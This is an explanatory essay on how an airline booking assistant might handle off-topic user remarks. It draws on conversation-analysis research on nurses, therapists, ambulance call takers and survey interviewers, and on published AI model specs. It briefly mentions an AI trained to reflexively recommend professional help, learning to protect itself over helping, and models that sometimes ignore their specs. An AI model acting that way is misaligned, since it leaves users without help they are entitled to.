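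The burden of asking (c) also grows with repetition. The first question may take the user only a few seconds, but by the fourth they may give up on the booking. If c rises from 1 to 3 and L stays at 10, the threshold rises from 0.09 to 0.23. Designers should count the questions the assistant has already asked and, where possible, combine a new one with progress on the task.

Setting L is harder, because a cautious company could make it so high that the assistant treats every mention of illness or sadness as a possible crisis, which would be another form of rigidity. Anthropic similarly warns that if Claude were trained always to recommend professional help when emotional topics come up, even when this isn't in the person's interest, it might learn that it cares more about covering itself than about helping the person.

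In an emergency, the assistant should not ask first, because a question delays help. The formula does not account for this delay, since it assigns no penalty to asking about a relevant tangent. If someone says they can't breathe, the assistant should tell them to call emergency services and leave any questions until afterwards.

### What operators may rule out and what users are owed

The operator's instructions may rule out some of the four options. OpenAI ranks its own rules first, then the developer's instructions and then the user's. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), developers direct their applications within OpenAI's boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old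 and found this ranking fundamentally unchanged.

In the 2025 edition, OpenAI justified giving developers "broad latitude" by arguing that those who restrict their users too much will lose out to competitors. In one example, a shop called Acme tells its assistant to steer questions about other shops towards Acme's own products. When a customer asks to buy a competitor's product, OpenAI's model answer begins with "No", followed by an offer to describe something similar. This answer is clearer than OpenAI's answer to the recipe user who wanted sports news, even though Acme's instruction to steer the conversation is more explicit.

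Anthropic also lets operators narrow what Claude does, but by default Claude should still tell users what it can't help with. ChatAI's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s Constitution With New Detail on Safety, Ethics, and Helpfulness* adds that Claude should direct people to emergency services or basic safety guidance when human life is at risk. Anthropic generally ranks ethical behaviour above helpfulness to operators and users, so an instruction to discuss only flights would be a poor reason to withhold an emergency number.

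OpenAI makes a similar promise, but it covers fewer people. In 2025, OpenAI committed to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. This is among what OpenAI calls its red-line principles, which Mowshowitz found unchanged in the new edition. OpenAI encouraged outside developers to do the same but didn't require it, because it "may not make sense in all cases". Someone using an airline's assistant built on an OpenAI model therefore can't rely on this commitment, and the airline would do well to put the duty into its own instructions.

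For tangents that an operator didn't foresee, both companies rely on the model's judgment. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand human intentions well enough to act sensibly where their instructions don't explicitly apply. Teaching them to do so is difficult, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little help with hard cases. An example in which someone using a recipe app burns their hand would teach a model more about when to leave the task than an easy one in which they ask for sports news.

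Models also don't always follow published rules. When OpenAI tested its models against the Model Spec, GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. These scores cover the whole Spec, so a model could do better or worse on tangents.

### What to do about the warfarin

The passenger said in their first message that the father was in hospital. Patients often volunteer details like this when they answer a doctor's questions. *Communication in Primary Healthcare* reviews work by Stivers and Heritage, who found that such additions let patients bring in concerns of their own. Here the detail could easily affect the booking, since the passenger may not know when they can come home. If the chance of that is about 0.3 and L is 10, the chance is well above the threshold of 0.09. The assistant should offer the Thursday flights and ask,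 in the same message, whether the passenger needs a return ticket they can change.

In the second message, the user asks whether warfarin is safe at the father's age. The assistant could reply briefly that doctors prescribe the drug to many older people, but that would sound like reassurance about the father, and the assistant knows nothing about his other medicines or medical history. Postponing the question wouldn't help either, because the airline will be no better able to answer it once the ticket is booked.

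That leaves asking a question or declining. The father might be planning to fly home with the passenger, so his health could matter to the booking. But he is in hospital and the passenger has mentioned only their own ticket, so the chance of this might be 0.02, which is below the threshold of 0.09. He might also be in immediate danger from the drug. With L at 100, the threshold falls to 0.01, but he already has doctors and nurses around him and nothing in the message suggests that anything has gone wrong, so the chance might be 0.002, which is also too low to justify a question.

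On these estimates, the assistant should decline to advise on the warfarin, suggest asking the hospital team or a pharmacist, and carry on with the Thursday flight. A little more information could change that. If the passenger asked to add the father to the return flight, the assistant should ask whether he needs medical clearance or help at the airport. If the passenger wrote that the father was back at home and his nose had been bleeding for an hour, the assistant should tell them to get urgent medical help before discussing tickets any further, because warfarin makes bleeding harder to stop.

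## Steering talk back gradually: what nurses and therapists do

The assistant should openly decline to answer the passenger's question about warfarin. When the passenger mentions earlier that their father is in hospital, the assistant need only acknowledge it before going on with the Thursday flight. Nurses and therapists often return to the task in this way, usually without announcing it. Recordings of their work show several ways to do this, and how a move that ends small talk pleasantly can go wrong when someone is describing a serious worry.

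### Five moves, from weak to strong

Antaki and Jahoda (2010), in *Psychotherapists' practices in keeping a session 'on-track'*, examined recordings of cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist and client work on the thoughts and habits behind a problem. Some of the clients had intellectual disabilities. The paper describes five practices, ranging from weak to strong. In the weakest, the therapist gives a minimal receipt, a short acknowledgement such as "right", even when the client's remark would normally deserve more. In the strongest, the therapist openly changes the topic. Three moves found in other researchers' recordings fall roughly in between: a factual question, a warm response to good news, and a summary or proverb.

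A minimal receipt lets the other person take the next turn but doesn't encourage them to continue. In *Keeping ‘small talk’ small in healthcare encounters*, Benwell and McCreaddie analysed recordings that three nurses at a Scottish hospital made over one day while assessing patients for surgery. One patient says that his mother is eighty and can't help his father any more. The nurse says "mhmm". He adds that his mother has problems of her own, trails off with "so", and says no more about it.

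A factual question is stronger because it requires an answer and lets the person asking choose what the answer will be about. *Misalignment as a Therapeutic Resource* (Voutilainen, Peräkylä and Ruusuvuori, 2010) follows a single session of cognitive therapy in Finland. The patient says that everything makes her stressed, including a seminar, and that she has decided to miss a job interview. The therapist asks whether she went to see the place, and she says, "Mm yeah." The therapist has an answer but hasn't responded to her distress, and the patient keeps coming back to it for the first twenty minutes.

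Unlike an airline's AI assistant, a therapist can have a good reason to withhold reassurance. Voutilainen and colleagues explain that, according to one theory of cognitive therapy, therapists should not give the reassurance a patient invites if it would confirm the patient's unhelpful expectations of other people.

A listener can also respond warmly to the one cheerful part of what someone has said. The sociologist Douglas Maynard calls this a good news exit, because agreeing that something is good tends to end the topic. When the Scottish patient says his father should be out of hospital that day, the nurse says "good", and again when he adds "hopefully". This is friendlier than a factual question, but it can be harder to resist, since anyone who wants to keep talking about the bad part has to contradict a kind remark.

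A summary or a proverb leaves even less to reply to. Paul Drew and Elizabeth Holt found that people in conversation often use figures of speech where a topic is about to end. Someone who has described a terrible week and hears "Well, it never rains but it pours" can agree, but the saying contains no detail to respond to. In a 2005 paper, Holt and Drew showed that a figure of speech can also work as a pivot, closing one subject while linking to the next.

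The person with the trouble can also end the topic, often with a joke. Another of the Scottish patients, whose younger sister has had two strokes, says the authorities have taken away her sister's driving licence but given her a bus pass, and starts to laugh. The nurse laughs too, then asks about the patient's own circulation.

In an announced shift, the speaker tells the other person that the subject is changing. *Managing the Therapeutic Relationship in Online Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression* (Ekberg, Barnes and colleagues, 2013) includes an example from therapy by instant message. A client, Brenda, has been describing a past relationship. Her therapist, Mark, comments on how long it lasted and then writes, "Hope you don't mind, I am going to switch topics". He says he would like to discuss the relationship another time and asks about her health, and she answers.

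Mark's message takes more control than any "mhmm", but in some ways it is more considerate. Brenda knows that Mark has changed the subject and could object, while the patient who spoke about his mother could only infer this from the nurse's lack of interest.

### Leaving a trouble by steps

Jefferson studied how people talk about troubles in ordinary conversation and found a constant tension between attending to the trouble and attending to "business as usual". In a 1984 paper, Jefferson called subjects that would sound wrong straight after a trouble "inappropriately next-positioned matters". For example, it would sound wrong to ask about seat preferences just after a passenger had mentioned a death. People can still reach such a subject by stepwise transition, moving through less painful matters until an ordinary subject no longer sounds callous.

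The conversation about the Scottish patient's parents goes partly this way. It begins when the nurse asks whether his family has a history of heart problems. He says his father has a "bit of angina" and adds, a second later, that this isn't bad at ninety. The nurse, who evidently already knows something about the father, asks how he is and whether the hospital had to admit him after his fall. The patient describes his father's pain and then his mother's difficulties.

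After her "mhmm" about the mother, the nurse asks whether the father lives near the patient. This is a step away from the trouble, because the question is still about the father but no longer about anyone's pain or exhaustion. The patient tells her where his father lives. After two seconds of silence, the nurse asks whether there is any family history of strokes. The return therefore ends with a disjunctive shift, but the patient accepts it, presumably because he knows the nurse has a list of questions.

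The nurse steers the talk back smoothly but passes over a possible problem. A ninety-year-old who has had a fall is about to come home to a wife who can't look after him, and the son is preparing for an operation. The nurse might have learned something useful by asking who would help them all.

A professional who offers sympathy face to face usually has to wait for at least a brief reply before moving on, but a therapist in a text chat can put the sympathy and the next question in the same message. Ekberg and colleagues found therapists doing this in a study of 149 sessions involving 22 clients and 10 therapists in the UK.

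The therapists acknowledged some answers with thanks and others with sympathy. A client called Amanda, asked about her four children, mentions that one has had mental health problems and is recovering from a heroin habit. The therapist writes "Thankyou for all that info" and asks whether the children are all from the same marriage. Amanda had written her answer as a list of facts and said little about how they affected her, so the reply sounds cold only out of context. When another client, Jennifer, writes that she has cut herself off from people for seven years, the same therapist says she is sorry to hear it, then asks about the bad situation at work that Jennifer mentioned earlier.

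A standard phrase of sympathy can also seem inadequate. A client, Debra, describes a partner who beat and raped her, and says her children were taken away. Mark replies, "I'm sorry to hear that. Have the kids been returned?" She tells him it took three months. Her answer shows that she understood the question, but not that five words of sympathy were enough. Ekberg and colleagues had no record of the time between messages, so they couldn't tell whether she hesitated before answering.

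### "Right" after a holiday and "right" after a breakdown

Two of Benwell and McCreaddie's extracts show how much depends on what the patient has just said. In one, a nurse has finished a man's ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and is removing the leads from his chest. She asks about a trip he has mentioned, which turns out to be a friend's birthday weekend. "Very good," she says. He doesn't treat this as the end of the subject, and after nearly two seconds he adds that the friends have done it for a couple of years. A little later she says "very good" again, and this time he sums up too, saying "it's a good laugh".

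The nurse apologises for sneezing, then says, "right that's you", meaning she has finished with the leads. He thanks her. They talk briefly about whether he can get some sleep before work, and she tells him to leave his shirt off so she can listen to his lungs.

In the other extract, the nurse is attaching leads for an ECG while a patient talks about his 23-year-old son, who has dyspraxia, which affects coordination. The nurse says "right". The patient describes the chaos of the previous night, when his son was clearing out his cupboards, and she asks whether the son is working. He says that his son had a "meltdown" at university, where he was studying computing. The nurse says "good", apparently about the university place. The patient then says that his son told him one night that he felt as if he were on the edge of a precipice, looking down at a black hole, and the nurse says "right".

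The patient goes on to explain how he persuaded his son to seek help from the university. He breaks off to offer to have his chest shaved, because the leads won't stick, but soon returns to his son, who graduated without honours. The nurse picks out the degree and calls it "absolutely brilliant". The patient agrees, then says his son is "murder to live with", leaves the oven on and the back door open, and seems to be getting worse. The nurse says "Mhmm", and the patient adds, "if that makes sense". She says nothing for 1.4 seconds, then tells him she needs him to lie still.

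The word "right" has a different function in each conversation. In "right that's you", it marks the end of a procedure, after both people have finished talking about the birthday weekend. After the remark about the black hole, it is a minimal receipt. The nurse acknowledges the information and leaves the patient free to continue, but she doesn't respond to what was alarming about it. She says "right" eight times in the published parts of this conversation, and the patient keeps talking.

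The nurse's changes of subject also look alike, since lying still for an ECG and having one's lungs checked are equally good reasons to stop chatting. But the birthday weekend needed no further discussion, whereas the patient had described what Benwell and McCreaddie take to be a possible breakdown and suicidal thoughts, and nobody had responded to either.

*It sounds silly now, but it was important then* (Burdett, Pino and colleagues, 2019) draws on Jefferson to describe two tasks people commonly face when they tell someone about a trouble. They have to get the other person to act as a listener and help that person appreciate what the trouble is like. If the patient felt he had managed neither, it would make sense for him to keep adding detail. The minimal receipts may therefore have prolonged the conversation they were supposed to contain.

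The good news exit failed for a similar reason. The nurse's praise for the degree was sincere enough for the patient to agree with, but it didn't address what worried him. He immediately went on to say how hard his son was to live with.

The two extracts have the same recording label, so they may come from a single assessment. If so, a difference in manner between two nurses can't explain why one return went smoothly and the other didn't.

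Benwell and McCreaddie are careful about blaming the nurse, and they can only speculate about her motives. She was having trouble with one of the leads, and the ethics board had allowed only sound recordings, which would have missed any sympathetic look she gave the patient. But they argue that the seriousness of the patient's trouble and his persistence may have merited a more focused response. The extract shows in detail how one such return failed, but three nurses on one day are too few to show how often they fail.

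After the remark about the black hole, the nurse could have said, "That must have been frightening. How is he now?" This would have acknowledged the father's fear and asked about the most urgent point. She could then have asked him to lie still, with a better idea of whether to return to the subject afterwards.

An assistant has fewer ways than a nurse to make a short acknowledgement sound kind. Ekberg and colleagues point out that therapists can use intonation to respond to feeling even with an "mm hm". A typed "Right." has no intonation, so some readers will find it curt.

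### How often people return to the task

These cases show how individual moves work, but not how often each one succeeds. In *Let's Try to Stay on Track*, Wen, Zeng and colleagues (2025) provide some counts from a very different setting. They filmed 19 sessions at a children's hospital in China, in which five therapists used play to teach communication skills to ten autistic boys aged two to six. They identified 87 digressions and noted whether the boy re-engaged with the task after the therapist's response.

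| What the therapist did | Example | Times used | Boy re-engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated the task, with a gesture or by moving objects | Takes away a toy truck and asks again which animal is on top | 19 | 15 (79%) |
| Closed the digression, then returned to the task | Says they have had enough of chocolates, then asks about a birthday | 4 | 2 (50%) |
| Worked the digression into the task | Says that a cartoon character the boy has named isn't in the water with the fish | 6 | 5 (83%) |
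| Acknowledged it briefly, then returned to the task | Says "That's nice", then suggests something to take on a picnic | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| Did what the boy wanted, then returned to the task | Moves the truck closer, then asks whether a doll needs medicine | 22 | 19 (86%) |
| Followed the new subject for a while, then returned to the task | Listens to the boy's address, then goes back to birthdays | 18 | 16 (89%) |
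| Followed the digression without returning | Makes a paper crab for a boy who has shouted "Crab!" | 4 | 3 (75%) |

When therapists went straight back to the task, as in the first three rows, the boys re-engaged 76 per cent of the time. When therapists first acknowledged the digression, did what the boy wanted or followed his lead, the boys re-engaged 85 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues call the second rate significantly higher, but they describe calculating only frequencies and percentages. With groups of 29 and 54 cases, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.3, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The 50 per cent for closing a digression is based on only four cases.

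The two least experienced therapists went straight back to the task in 12 of their 20 cases, compared with 17 of 67 for the other three. Because the therapists chose their responses to suit the child, any real difference might reflect either the therapists' skill or the boys they were treating.

Still, the counts provide no evidence that a short acknowledgement or a small favour makes it harder to return to the topic. Wen and colleagues, citing Antaki and Jahoda, warn that a therapist who is too rigid may dismiss the child's way of communicating, while one who is too accommodating may hold back the child's progress.

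The percentages come from preschool boys in therapy, so they probably don't apply to adults booking flights, but two of the techniques might. If a passenger asks for prices in euros halfway through choosing a seat, the assistant can convert them and go back to the seats. It can also work an off-topic remark into the task, as the therapist did with the cartoon character.

### Who steers in text-based therapy

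Someone who describes a problem at a professional's invitation has some claim to decide what belongs in the story. In *How practitioners deal with their clients' "off-track" talk*, Antaki (2014) considers consultations where clients describe intimate problems before the practitioner offers a view. A therapist who redirects the talk may be keeping it on track or taking it away from what the client came to discuss.

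In *Taking a turn for the better*, Nguyen, Jung and colleagues (2024) measured how patients and therapists share control over a conversation's direction on Talkspace, an online therapy platform. They use "redirection" for any change of direction, by either person, that the other goes along with, whether or not it returns to a task.

In one of their examples, lightly paraphrased for privacy, a therapist observes that a patient's anxiety doesn't arise in relationships. The patient agrees. The therapist then asks where the strong reaction to being alone comes from, and the patient says it probably has to do with family. To measure how far the question changed the conversation, Nguyen and colleagues compare two probabilities. P is the probability of the patient's reply given the question. Q is the probability of the same reply if the therapist had merely repeated the earlier observation. In both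 cases, the calculation also takes account of what the patient said in between. The redirection score is

R = log [ (P/(1 − P)) / (Q/(1 − Q)) ].

Suppose P is 0.20 and Q is 0.02. The odds are then 0.25 and about 0.02, a ratio of roughly 12, and R is about 2.5. If the reply is equally likely either way, R is zero. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the probabilities with Gemma-2B, a small language model they trained further on 8,000 therapy conversations.

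The score depends on the reply because one person can't redirect a conversation alone. In another example, a therapist asks whether a patient plans to speak to a daughter first or wait to speak to her counsellor. The patient replies, "I'll just ground her and take things away." The question scores low because the patient carries on in the same direction as before.

To check the measure, one of the researchers judged which exchange in each of ten pairs of short exchanges contained more redirection, without knowing how the pairs had been selected. The judgments matched the measure for all ten pairs, and matched the best of three alternative measures for eight. The test was fairly easy, because each pair compared the highest-scoring message in a course of therapy with the lowest.

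Nguyen and colleagues then examined 3,764 courses of therapy with at least ten sessions each. Both patients and therapists redirected the conversation less in the last five sessions than in the first five, but patients did a larger share of the redirecting.

A second comparison covered 817 relationships that patients had ended because they were dissatisfied with the therapist or the relationship. In the first three sessions, these patients' redirection scores averaged 6.06, compared with 6.91 in a control group of the same size whose members hadn't cancelled or asked for another therapist. The therapists' scores didn't differ between the groups.

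A separate measure of attempts to change direction also showed no difference between the two groups of patients. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the dissatisfied patients tried as often as the others, but their therapists didn't go along with them. This is plausible, though finding no difference doesn't prove that both groups tried equally often. The study was also observational, so a poor match between patient and therapist could have caused both the low scores and the dissatisfaction.

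Most passengers want an airline's assistant to focus on their booking, and few will build a relationship with it over ten sessions. But an assistant that always returns to its own last question could miss that a user is trying to change the subject for a good reason. A passenger who stops choosing seats to ask about the refund rules may be deciding whether to travel at all.

### Three replies about a father in hospital

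The assistant could acknowledge the passenger's remark about the hospital in the weakest way: "Thanks for letting me know. There are seats on Thursday at 9.40 and 15.15. Which would you like?"

The assistant could offer sympathy and use the news to help with the booking: "I'm sorry your dad's in hospital. The 9.40 on Thursday would get you there by lunchtime, and there's another flight at 15.15. Which would you like? If you don't know yet when you'll be coming home, I can look for a return ticket you can change."

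Or it could announce a return to the task: "I'm sorry your dad's in hospital. Let's leave that to one side and sort out your flight. There are seats on Thursday at 9.40 and 15.15. Which would you like?"

All of these replies ask the passenger to choose a flight, so any of them would probably move the booking forward. The passenger mentioned the hospital roughly as information, without saying they were upset, and the simple thanks treats it that way. Someone in a hurry might well prefer this reply. But an assistant that uses the same phrase every time will eventually thank someone for letting it know that their father is dying.

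The announced return is the most forceful reply and the least suitable one here. The passenger hasn't left the task, so "Let's leave that to one side" would treat the reason for the journey as a distraction. An announcement would make more sense if the passenger had sent several messages about the father's treatment while the morning flight was selling out. Even then, the assistant should give the shortage of seats as its reason: "There's only one seat left on the 9.40. Shall I book it before we go on?" It shouldn't copy Mark's promise to return to the subject another time, for the same reason that it shouldn't postpone the warfarin question.

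The sympathetic reply is the best of the three. It responds to the news in one short sentence, then uses the news to say something relevant to the task, as the therapist did with the cartoon character. The arrival time and a changeable ticket both matter to someone visiting a hospital. The passenger can choose a flight, ask about the return or say more about the father without resisting the assistant's reply.

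If the passenger then wrote, "They don't think he'll last the week," repeating that there were seats on Thursday would be like the nurse's "right". The assistant should say that it is very sorry and offer the first available flight, even if it leaves before Thursday.

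## Keeping to a task on the telephone: call centres, helplines and survey interviews

A nurse with a checklist can still choose when to chat and when to move on. Many people who answer telephones at work have less freedom, because their employer has decided what they should ask and in what order. An operator who writes instructions for an AI assistant similarly settles much of the conversation before the customer types anything. Recorded calls show what happens when a caller says something the script didn't allow for, and how experienced staff respond.

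### Ambulance callers who tell their story too soon

In Perth, Western Australia, ambulance call takers follow a script called the Medical Priority Dispatch System. They ask for the address first, so that an ambulance can still find the patient if the line goes dead, and then for the telephone number. They say "okay tell me exactly what happened" only after that. Callers don't know this order, and many want to begin by saying what is wrong.

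Riou, Ball and colleagues (2018), in *Hijacking the dispatch protocol*, studied 200 calls about patients who were in cardiac arrest when the paramedics arrived. In 66 of the calls, the caller gave the reason for calling before the call taker asked for it. Call takers cut off ten of these callers before they could say what the problem was. In 19 of the 66 calls, they didn't acknowledge the news. One woman said, "I think my husband's just died," and the call taker replied, "what's the address". The call taker had typed "? husband dead" into the computer, but the caller couldn't know that. Similarly, if an AI assistant takes a customer's remark into account without mentioning it, the customer has no way of knowing.

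Sometimes information given early in a call gets lost. One young woman gave her address and added, "and she can't breathe", just as the call taker was repeating the address back, so the call taker may not have heard. When the call taker later asked what had happened, the caller said that her mother had collapsed and was making funny noises, and her father called out that it was a seizure. She didn't mention the breathing again until the call taker reached the scripted question about it. This time she said only that her mother was "finding it hard to breathe", and when the call taker pressed her on whether her mother was breathing, she said "yeah".

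The call taker didn't recognise the cardiac arrest, so nobody told the daughter how to start resuscitation, and her mother died. The mother might have died anyway, since only about 4 per cent of such patients in Perth survived to leave hospital. But the caller had given the clearest answer before being asked, and people don't usually repeat what they think they have already told you.

An early explanation also changes how callers hear the scripted question. A woman who has already said that her husband has collapsed will reasonably take "tell me exactly what happened" as a request for more. In one call, the caller mentioned the husband's asthma and then his upset stomach before saying that he was unconscious. Other callers had nothing to add. Ten of the 66 who had given their reason early began their answer with "I don't know" or "dunno", compared with six of the other 134.

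In seven calls, the call taker dropped the scripted question and repeated the caller's words instead. "So your husband's collapsed?" one call taker asked. "Yes love," said the caller, and the call taker could go on to the next question. All seven callers treated the repeat as something to confirm, though they could still add to it, as one did with "and he's not breathing".

Riou and colleagues think this is probably quicker, but they don't recommend changing the script based on seven calls. Staff also have a reason to avoid it, because auditors count leaving out the scripted question as a "moderate deviation" and could regard the repeat as a leading question, which the rules forbid. The ban on leading questions makes sense when a call taker is guessing at the problem, but less so when the caller has just described it.

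A smaller departure from the script may help too. *'Tell me exactly what's happened'* (2017) examined how call takers varied the same prompt in 188 calls. When they said "what's happened" instead of "what happened", callers were more likely to give a short report than a story.

Designers could use the repeat in an assistant that has to fill in a form. The airline passenger has already said that their father is in hospital. If the form later requires a reason for the change, asking "What is the reason for your change?" would suggest that the assistant hadn't read the first message. If the assistant instead asks "You're changing because your father is in hospital, is that right?", the passenger only has to say yes.

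### Three answers to one question

*A conversation analytical study of call openings in Emergency Medical Service calls* (Kirby, Voss and colleagues, 2024) examined a service in England where call takers instead start by asking whether the patient is breathing. The call takers have no clinical training, so the script supplies the medical judgment. An evaluation found that the opening questions helped call takers identify, within 30 seconds, 75 per cent of the patients who needed an immediate response.

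This causes problems because people ringing for an ambulance expect to say what has happened and where. In one call, the caller first answers "no" to the question about breathing, then says that a man has collapsed and has blood coming out of his mouth. The call taker checks, and this time the caller says "yeah" and mentions the blood again. At the third attempt, the caller gives the only reliable answer of the three, "I don't know he's in the pub I'm out here".

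In half of the 38 calls, the caller tried to explain the emergency during these opening questions. The rate across all ambulance calls could be lower, because Kirby and colleagues deliberately included some unusual cases, such as calls that staff had moved to a higher or lower priority. It also isn't clear that letting callers explain first would be better. Riou and colleagues cite a comparison between Richmond in the United States, where call takers asked for the address first, and Oslo, where they asked for the problem first. The two services didn't differ significantly in how well they recognised cardiac arrest.

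A misunderstanding about why a call-taker is asking questions can become a quarrel. Park's *The simple words that saves lives* describes a 1984 case in which a man in Dallas called the emergency services because his elderly mother was struggling to breathe or had stopped breathing. He and the dispatcher argued about her condition for several minutes. He grew exasperated and wouldn't give straight answers to many of the questions, and the dispatcher hung up with "'kay, b'bye". Paramedics reached the house too late to help her. The sociologist Tanya Stivers told Park that the son found the questions antagonistic and "didn't hear" that they were meant to help his mother.

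Whalen, Zimmerman and Whalen (1988) devote *When words fail* to this call and argue that the effect of words depends on where they come in the conversation and how the other person treats them. Out of context, the son's description of a life-threatening problem should have been enough to get help. But once he and the dispatcher were arguing, further questions could sound to him like doubt, and his refusals to answer could give the dispatcher a reason to doubt him.

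A call can also go wrong without a quarrel. *Something really weird has happened* (2015) analyses a fatal case in which questions about who the caller was, where she was and how she was involved kept drawing attention away from the possible danger. The caller also contributed to this by failing to make the urgency clear. Both papers analyse single calls chosen because they ended badly, so they can show how such failures develop but not how common they are.

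### When every respondent hears the same words

Survey organisations use scripts to make answers comparable. If every interviewer reads out exactly the same question, differences between the answers should come from the respondents. A strict interviewer therefore can't explain what a question means, even to someone who asks. Critics argue that the same words can mean different things to different people. For instance, when a survey asks whether they have bought any furniture, respondents may differ on whether a lamp counts.

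In *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error*, Schober and Conrad (1997) tested the two approaches by telephone. Professional interviewers from the US Census Bureau called people in a laboratory, who answered on behalf of fictional characters. The researchers had written the characters' circumstances, so they knew the correct answers. Some interviewers had to keep to the script, while others could explain the questions in their own words.

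When the circumstances were straightforward, nearly all the answers were correct with either method. When they were awkward, as with the lamp, 28 per cent of answers were correct in the strict interviews and 87 per cent in the flexible ones. The flexible interviews took about eleven and a half minutes, compared with about three and a half for the strict ones.

Whether flexible interviewing is worth the extra time depends on how many people have awkward circumstances. It raised accuracy in awkward cases by 59 percentage points, so it would raise overall accuracy by about 6 points if one case in ten is awkward and by about 30 if half are. The researchers had written many awkward cases into the scenarios, so an ordinary survey would probably need less extra time. In *Conversational Interviewing and Data Quality*, a later overview of their experiments, Conrad and Schober also concluded that flexible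 interviewing helps when people's circumstances are atypical.

A flexible interviewer might also influence people's answers, which the strict method is supposed to prevent. West, Conrad and colleagues (2018) tested for this in a national face-to-face survey, reported in *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* Flexible interviewing improved the answers again, and answers didn't depend much more on which interviewer a person got than they did with strict interviewing.

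Interviewers don't always follow their script. According to Conrad and Schober (2000), interviewers at one organisation departed from strict technique 20 per cent of the time on average. At another, the rate ranged from 4 to 36 per cent depending on the question, which suggests that some questions were much harder than others to ask as written.

An airline's assistant faces the lamp problem whenever it asks for information. Suppose it asks how many bags a passenger has, and the passenger replies, "Does a pushchair count?" The passenger needs to know this before replying, so the question isn't a tangent. Repeating the original question instead of answering would save a sentence but risk an incorrect booking. Explaining what counts as a bag only when someone asks would keep most conversations short, but it wouldn't help a passenger who wrongly assumed that the pushchair didn't count.

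### Scripted friendliness

Commercial call centres often tell staff how to sound as well as what to ask. Hultgren (2008), in *Linguistic Regulation and Interactional Reality*, uses the term linguistic regulation for writing down and enforcing rules about how employees speak to customers. A company might require staff to use the customer's name, or to express sympathy when something has gone wrong. Managers can check calls against these rules, which also protect customers from rudeness.

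In 2000, the linguist Deborah Cameron published an influential criticism of this kind of control. *Language management and language work in a multilingual call center* (2019) places her among several researchers who think scripts dehumanise staff and take the skill out of their work, but it defends scripts in its own case study. The call centre used them to teach staff to work in another language and to assess their fluency, and depended on them to serve customers in several languages.

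In *Text trajectories in a multilingual call centre*, Woydack and Rampton (2016) followed a calling script through a workplace instead of judging it by its wording alone. In the working-paper version, Tovar and Rampton (2015) complain that critics seldom look closely at how workers use their scripts. They found that staff had a good deal of freedom, individually and together, to adapt the text. A written script is therefore weak evidence of what customers hear. An assistant's written instructions are likewise weak evidence of what it tells users, although a model that departs from them may not do so as sensibly as an experienced member of staff.

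The objection about workers' skills doesn't apply directly to an AI model, because it has no career that could become dull. The objection about customers still applies, because a model told to be warm can fall back on a stock phrase as easily as a clerk with a script.

Some evidence suggests that friendliness can also make a call less successful. Loughborough University's *Transforming communication training to improve engagement and experience* summarises research by Elizabeth Stokoe and colleagues on unsolicited sales calls to businesses. Calls in which the salesperson skipped the opening small talk were more likely to end with an appointment. Salespeople may have skipped it when the other person already sounded interested, so the small talk may not have caused the difference. Someone who has contacted an airline to change a flight is also in a different position from someone whose work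 a salesperson has interrupted, although neither has asked for a chat.

This research concentrates on staff, which makes it a poor guide to how often customers digress or what happens when they do.

### Patients who have to push

Receptionists at doctors' surgeries often have too little guidance. *Impact of the clinically oriented roles of a general practice receptionist*, a review of earlier research, found that they typically work without structured support, even though part of their job is deciding where patients should go next.

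In *Patient burden during appointment-making telephone calls to GP practices*, Sikveland, Stokoe and Symonds (2016) studied patients' calls to three UK surgeries. They identified a problem they call patient burden, which arises when patients have to keep pushing for a service that the receptionist could have offered. It appears after the receptionist turns down the patient's first request and after the receptionist starts to end the call.

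For example, when a patient asks for an appointment, the receptionist may say only that the surgery is fully booked. The patient then has to think of asking about another day, a telephone consultation or whatever else the surgery might provide, even though the receptionist knows the options and the patient may not. According to Loughborough University's *New research sheds light on the real experience of calling the GP* (2016), the more effective receptionists offered an alternative immediately. If X-ray results weren't ready, for instance, a receptionist could offer to call back when they were.

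An unclear next step causes trouble at the end of a call. *Helpful receptionists can boost patient satisfaction* (2016), a report from MDDUS, a professional body for doctors and dentists, describes receptionists who didn't sum up what would happen next, such as an appointment or a call back. A patient who isn't sure whether anyone will ring has to reopen the conversation while the receptionist is trying to end it.

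The researchers counted how often patient burden occurred at each surgery in 447 recorded calls and compared the results with scores from the GP Patient Survey, a national survey of patients' experiences. Satisfaction scores were lower at surgeries where patients had to push more often.

The recordings are good evidence that the problem exists, since anyone can hear the patients pushing. The evidence for a link with satisfaction is weaker because it comes from only three surgeries. Even if burden and satisfaction were unrelated, three surgeries would rank in exactly opposite orders on the two measures one time in six. The surgeries may also have differed in other ways. For example, a surgery with plenty of free appointments would turn down fewer requests, so its patients would have less need to push and would be more satisfied, however its receptionists spoke.

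### Training staff with real calls

Companies usually train staff for difficult calls with role play. Stokoe compared real police interviews with training exercises and found that actors playing suspects did things that real suspects didn't, because the actors faced no consequences. Trainee officers also made their skills more obvious, as a learner on a driving test turns their whole head towards the mirror so that the examiner will notice.

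Stokoe (2014), in *The Conversation Analytic Role-play Method (CARM)*, describes an alternative in which the trainer plays a recording of a real call line by line, with the transcript appearing on a screen, and stops before a difficult reply. Participants discuss what they would say next, then hear what the call-taker said and how the caller responded.

In one recording from a mediation service for quarrelling neighbours, the mediator asks a seemingly harmless question, "Have you spoken to her about it at all." The caller answers, "I won't speak to 'er," and soon adds that if they did, they would probably hit her. Mediation consists of talking, so the mediator now has to persuade someone who has just explained why talking is impossible. An airline's assistant could create a similar obstacle by asking, "Have you tried changing the flight in our app?" The customer will describe what went wrong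 or, if they haven't tried, may feel they ought to explain why.

Another mediator explains that the service doesn't take sides or decide who is right. After two and a half seconds of silence, the caller says that the neighbour probably wouldn't cooperate. Stokoe found that callers tended to turn mediation down after hearing what it didn't do, and that more of them stayed interested when mediators explained how the process worked. Callers had generally rung to complain about somebody else, so they weren't looking for an impartial service.

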